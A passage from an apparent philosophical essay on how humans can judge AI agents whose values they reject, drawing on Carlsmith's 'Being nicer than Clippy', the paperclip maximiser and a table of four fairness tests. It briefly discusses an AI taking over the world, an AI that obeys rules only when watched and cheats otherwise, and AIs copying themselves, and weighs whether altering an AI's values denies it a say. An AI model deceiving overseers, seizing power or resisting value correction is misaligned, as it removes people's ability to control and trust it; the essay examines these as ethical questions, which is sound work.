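Both methods had worked in earlier research on a related bias, the tendency to think that people we like are more moral. *The boundary conditions of the liking bias in moral character judgments* reports that learning morally relevant facts about a person can also weaken or remove that bias, though this depends largely on the judge's relationship with the person. Specific facts about what an AI has done may therefore help a judge more than a general warning to be fair. Nobody has shown this for AI, and a human judge's relationship with a rival machine might be difficult.

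### Four tests for a biased judge

A judge who can't rely on a warning can still ask questions that make it harder to favour her own side. The table applies four of these questions to the superintelligence that follows Jesus and to the paperclip maximiser.

| Question | Superintelligence that follows Jesus | Paperclip maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Would my verdict hold if the parties changed places? | Its supporters must be willing to accept the same treatment from a machine that is just as sure of a creed they reject | I can condemn it for killing, but not merely for preferring paperclips to music |
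| What would I accept on reflection? | Probably feeding the hungry, perhaps not abolishing borders | Almost certainly not a universe of paperclips |
| What would an impartial observer say? | The hungry have a stronger claim to food than a billionaire has to a fortune, but the protests count too | People should survive, unless the observer gives equal weight to every agent's wishes and the maximiser makes enough copies of itself |
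| Is my objection to its conduct or its goal? | Its conduct, if it seizes fortunes and disarms countries by force | Both, but its conduct is enough to condemn it |

Imagining oneself in another's place tests only whether an agent applies its values consistently. A paperclip maximiser would pass, like Hare's fanatic, because it would let others turn it into paperclips if that increased the total number of paperclips.

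Reflection can correct mistakes that a test of consistency would miss. Yudkowsky once proposed that an extremely advanced AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what people would want if they were wiser and better informed, as far as their wishes then agreed. But as with the ancient Greeks, nobody knows what people would value after reflection, and they might not all agree. One of Christiano's readers said that he would not much mind a universe of paperclips, since humanity would at least have left a permanent mark on it. A paperclip maximiser that reflected on its own values would presumably still want paperclips.

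Reflection can also come too late. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith imagines a man who asks a genie what he ought to do while his mother is drowning. The genie answers that he should have saved her. Similarly, an AI that took over the world to find out whether it should do so might learn that it had already done wrong.

To apply Smith's test to a conflict between humans and machines, someone has to decide whose wishes the impartial spectator counts. Carlsmith is tempted to count everyone's and add nothing of his own, but he rejects this as a complete morality because it would give weight to the wishes of sadists. Yet a spectator who ignores those wishes relies on a value that sadists don't share.

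The question about conduct requires the least agreement. A judge can condemn an AI for killing, deceiving people or breaking its promises without deciding what its goal is worth. It is also easier to find out whether an AI lied than whether paperclips matter. The judge still needs a view about rights, though. The commenter could reply that governments already tax the rich without their individual consent, and that some fortunes were unjustly acquired. And even perfect conduct wouldn't show whether an AI's goal is good.

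### Treating an agent whose values one rejects

Carlsmith imagines a society like ours with one extra group, humans who like paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, and they spend their own money on boxes of paperclips, which fill their garages and sometimes their living rooms. By ordinary liberal standards this is their own business, as stamp collecting would be.

He then supposes that these people are cleverer and better organised than everyone else. Without cheating anyone, they gradually become more powerful than all other groups combined. They will always respect other people's rights, and everyone else will live very comfortably, but most of the future's resources will become paperclips.

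Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but a very different kind of disaster from an invasion, because nobody would have been killed or robbed. It is more like losing a race to settle uninhabited land, and it would not justify the violence that people may use in self-defence. Someone who says that an AI has "the wrong values" may fear being killed or fear a worthless future, and these fears call for different responses.

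Being nicer than Clippy, a nickname for the paperclip maximiser, means giving some weight to what other agents want just because they want it. For Carlsmith, this includes not killing or enslaving them, and helping them on their own terms when this is easy. He thinks we should try to be the kind of agents that aliens would not fear if they were about to create us. Many human ideals fail this test. For example, a utilitarian with unlimited power would, in theory, also have a reason to kill everyone and use their atoms to produce pleasure more efficiently.

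Carlsmith's tolerance does not extend to torture or slavery, even on someone's own property. He notes that when Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine changing an alien society by force, Yudkowsky gave the aliens something like factory farming. Carlsmith thinks it would probably have been right to leave the aliens mostly alone if they had peacefully made paperclips and nobody had suffered.

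He would also give peaceful AIs that deserve moral concern some influence over a society they share with us. That may be hard to combine with safety. Bradley and Saad (2024) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if we create AIs that deserve moral concern, it will be extremely difficult to avoid both mistreating them and letting unaligned ones threaten humanity. For example, changing an AI's values might protect people but deny the AI a say in what it cares about.

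One reader of Carlsmith's essay doubted that such tolerance would last. The reader argued that an AI that follows rules only when it has to can do everything a consistently honest one can, and can also cheat when nobody is looking. It might not need allies either, since it could make copies of itself. Carlsmith concedes that much of tolerance's practical value depends on the parties having roughly comparable power. He thinks humans and AIs may well go through a period when their power is comparable, and that people could use that period to offer AIs a fair arrangement worth joining.

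Another reader complained that paperclips make the question too easy, because nobody sees any value in them. Mozart might have hated modern electronic music, or he might have recognised its makers as fellow musicians. An AI's goals could likewise seem strange at first and later turn out to have some value by standards we already hold. This is probably the most likely way for people to discover that an agent with other values was right about something.

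But tolerant people can still lose nearly everything they care about. Carlsmith describes a future in which everyone respects property and obeys the law, yet love, joy and even consciousness have disappeared. To prevent that, people who value these things need enough power to preserve them. They can compete for that power with the humans who like paperclips, as long as they do not treat a difference in taste as a crime.
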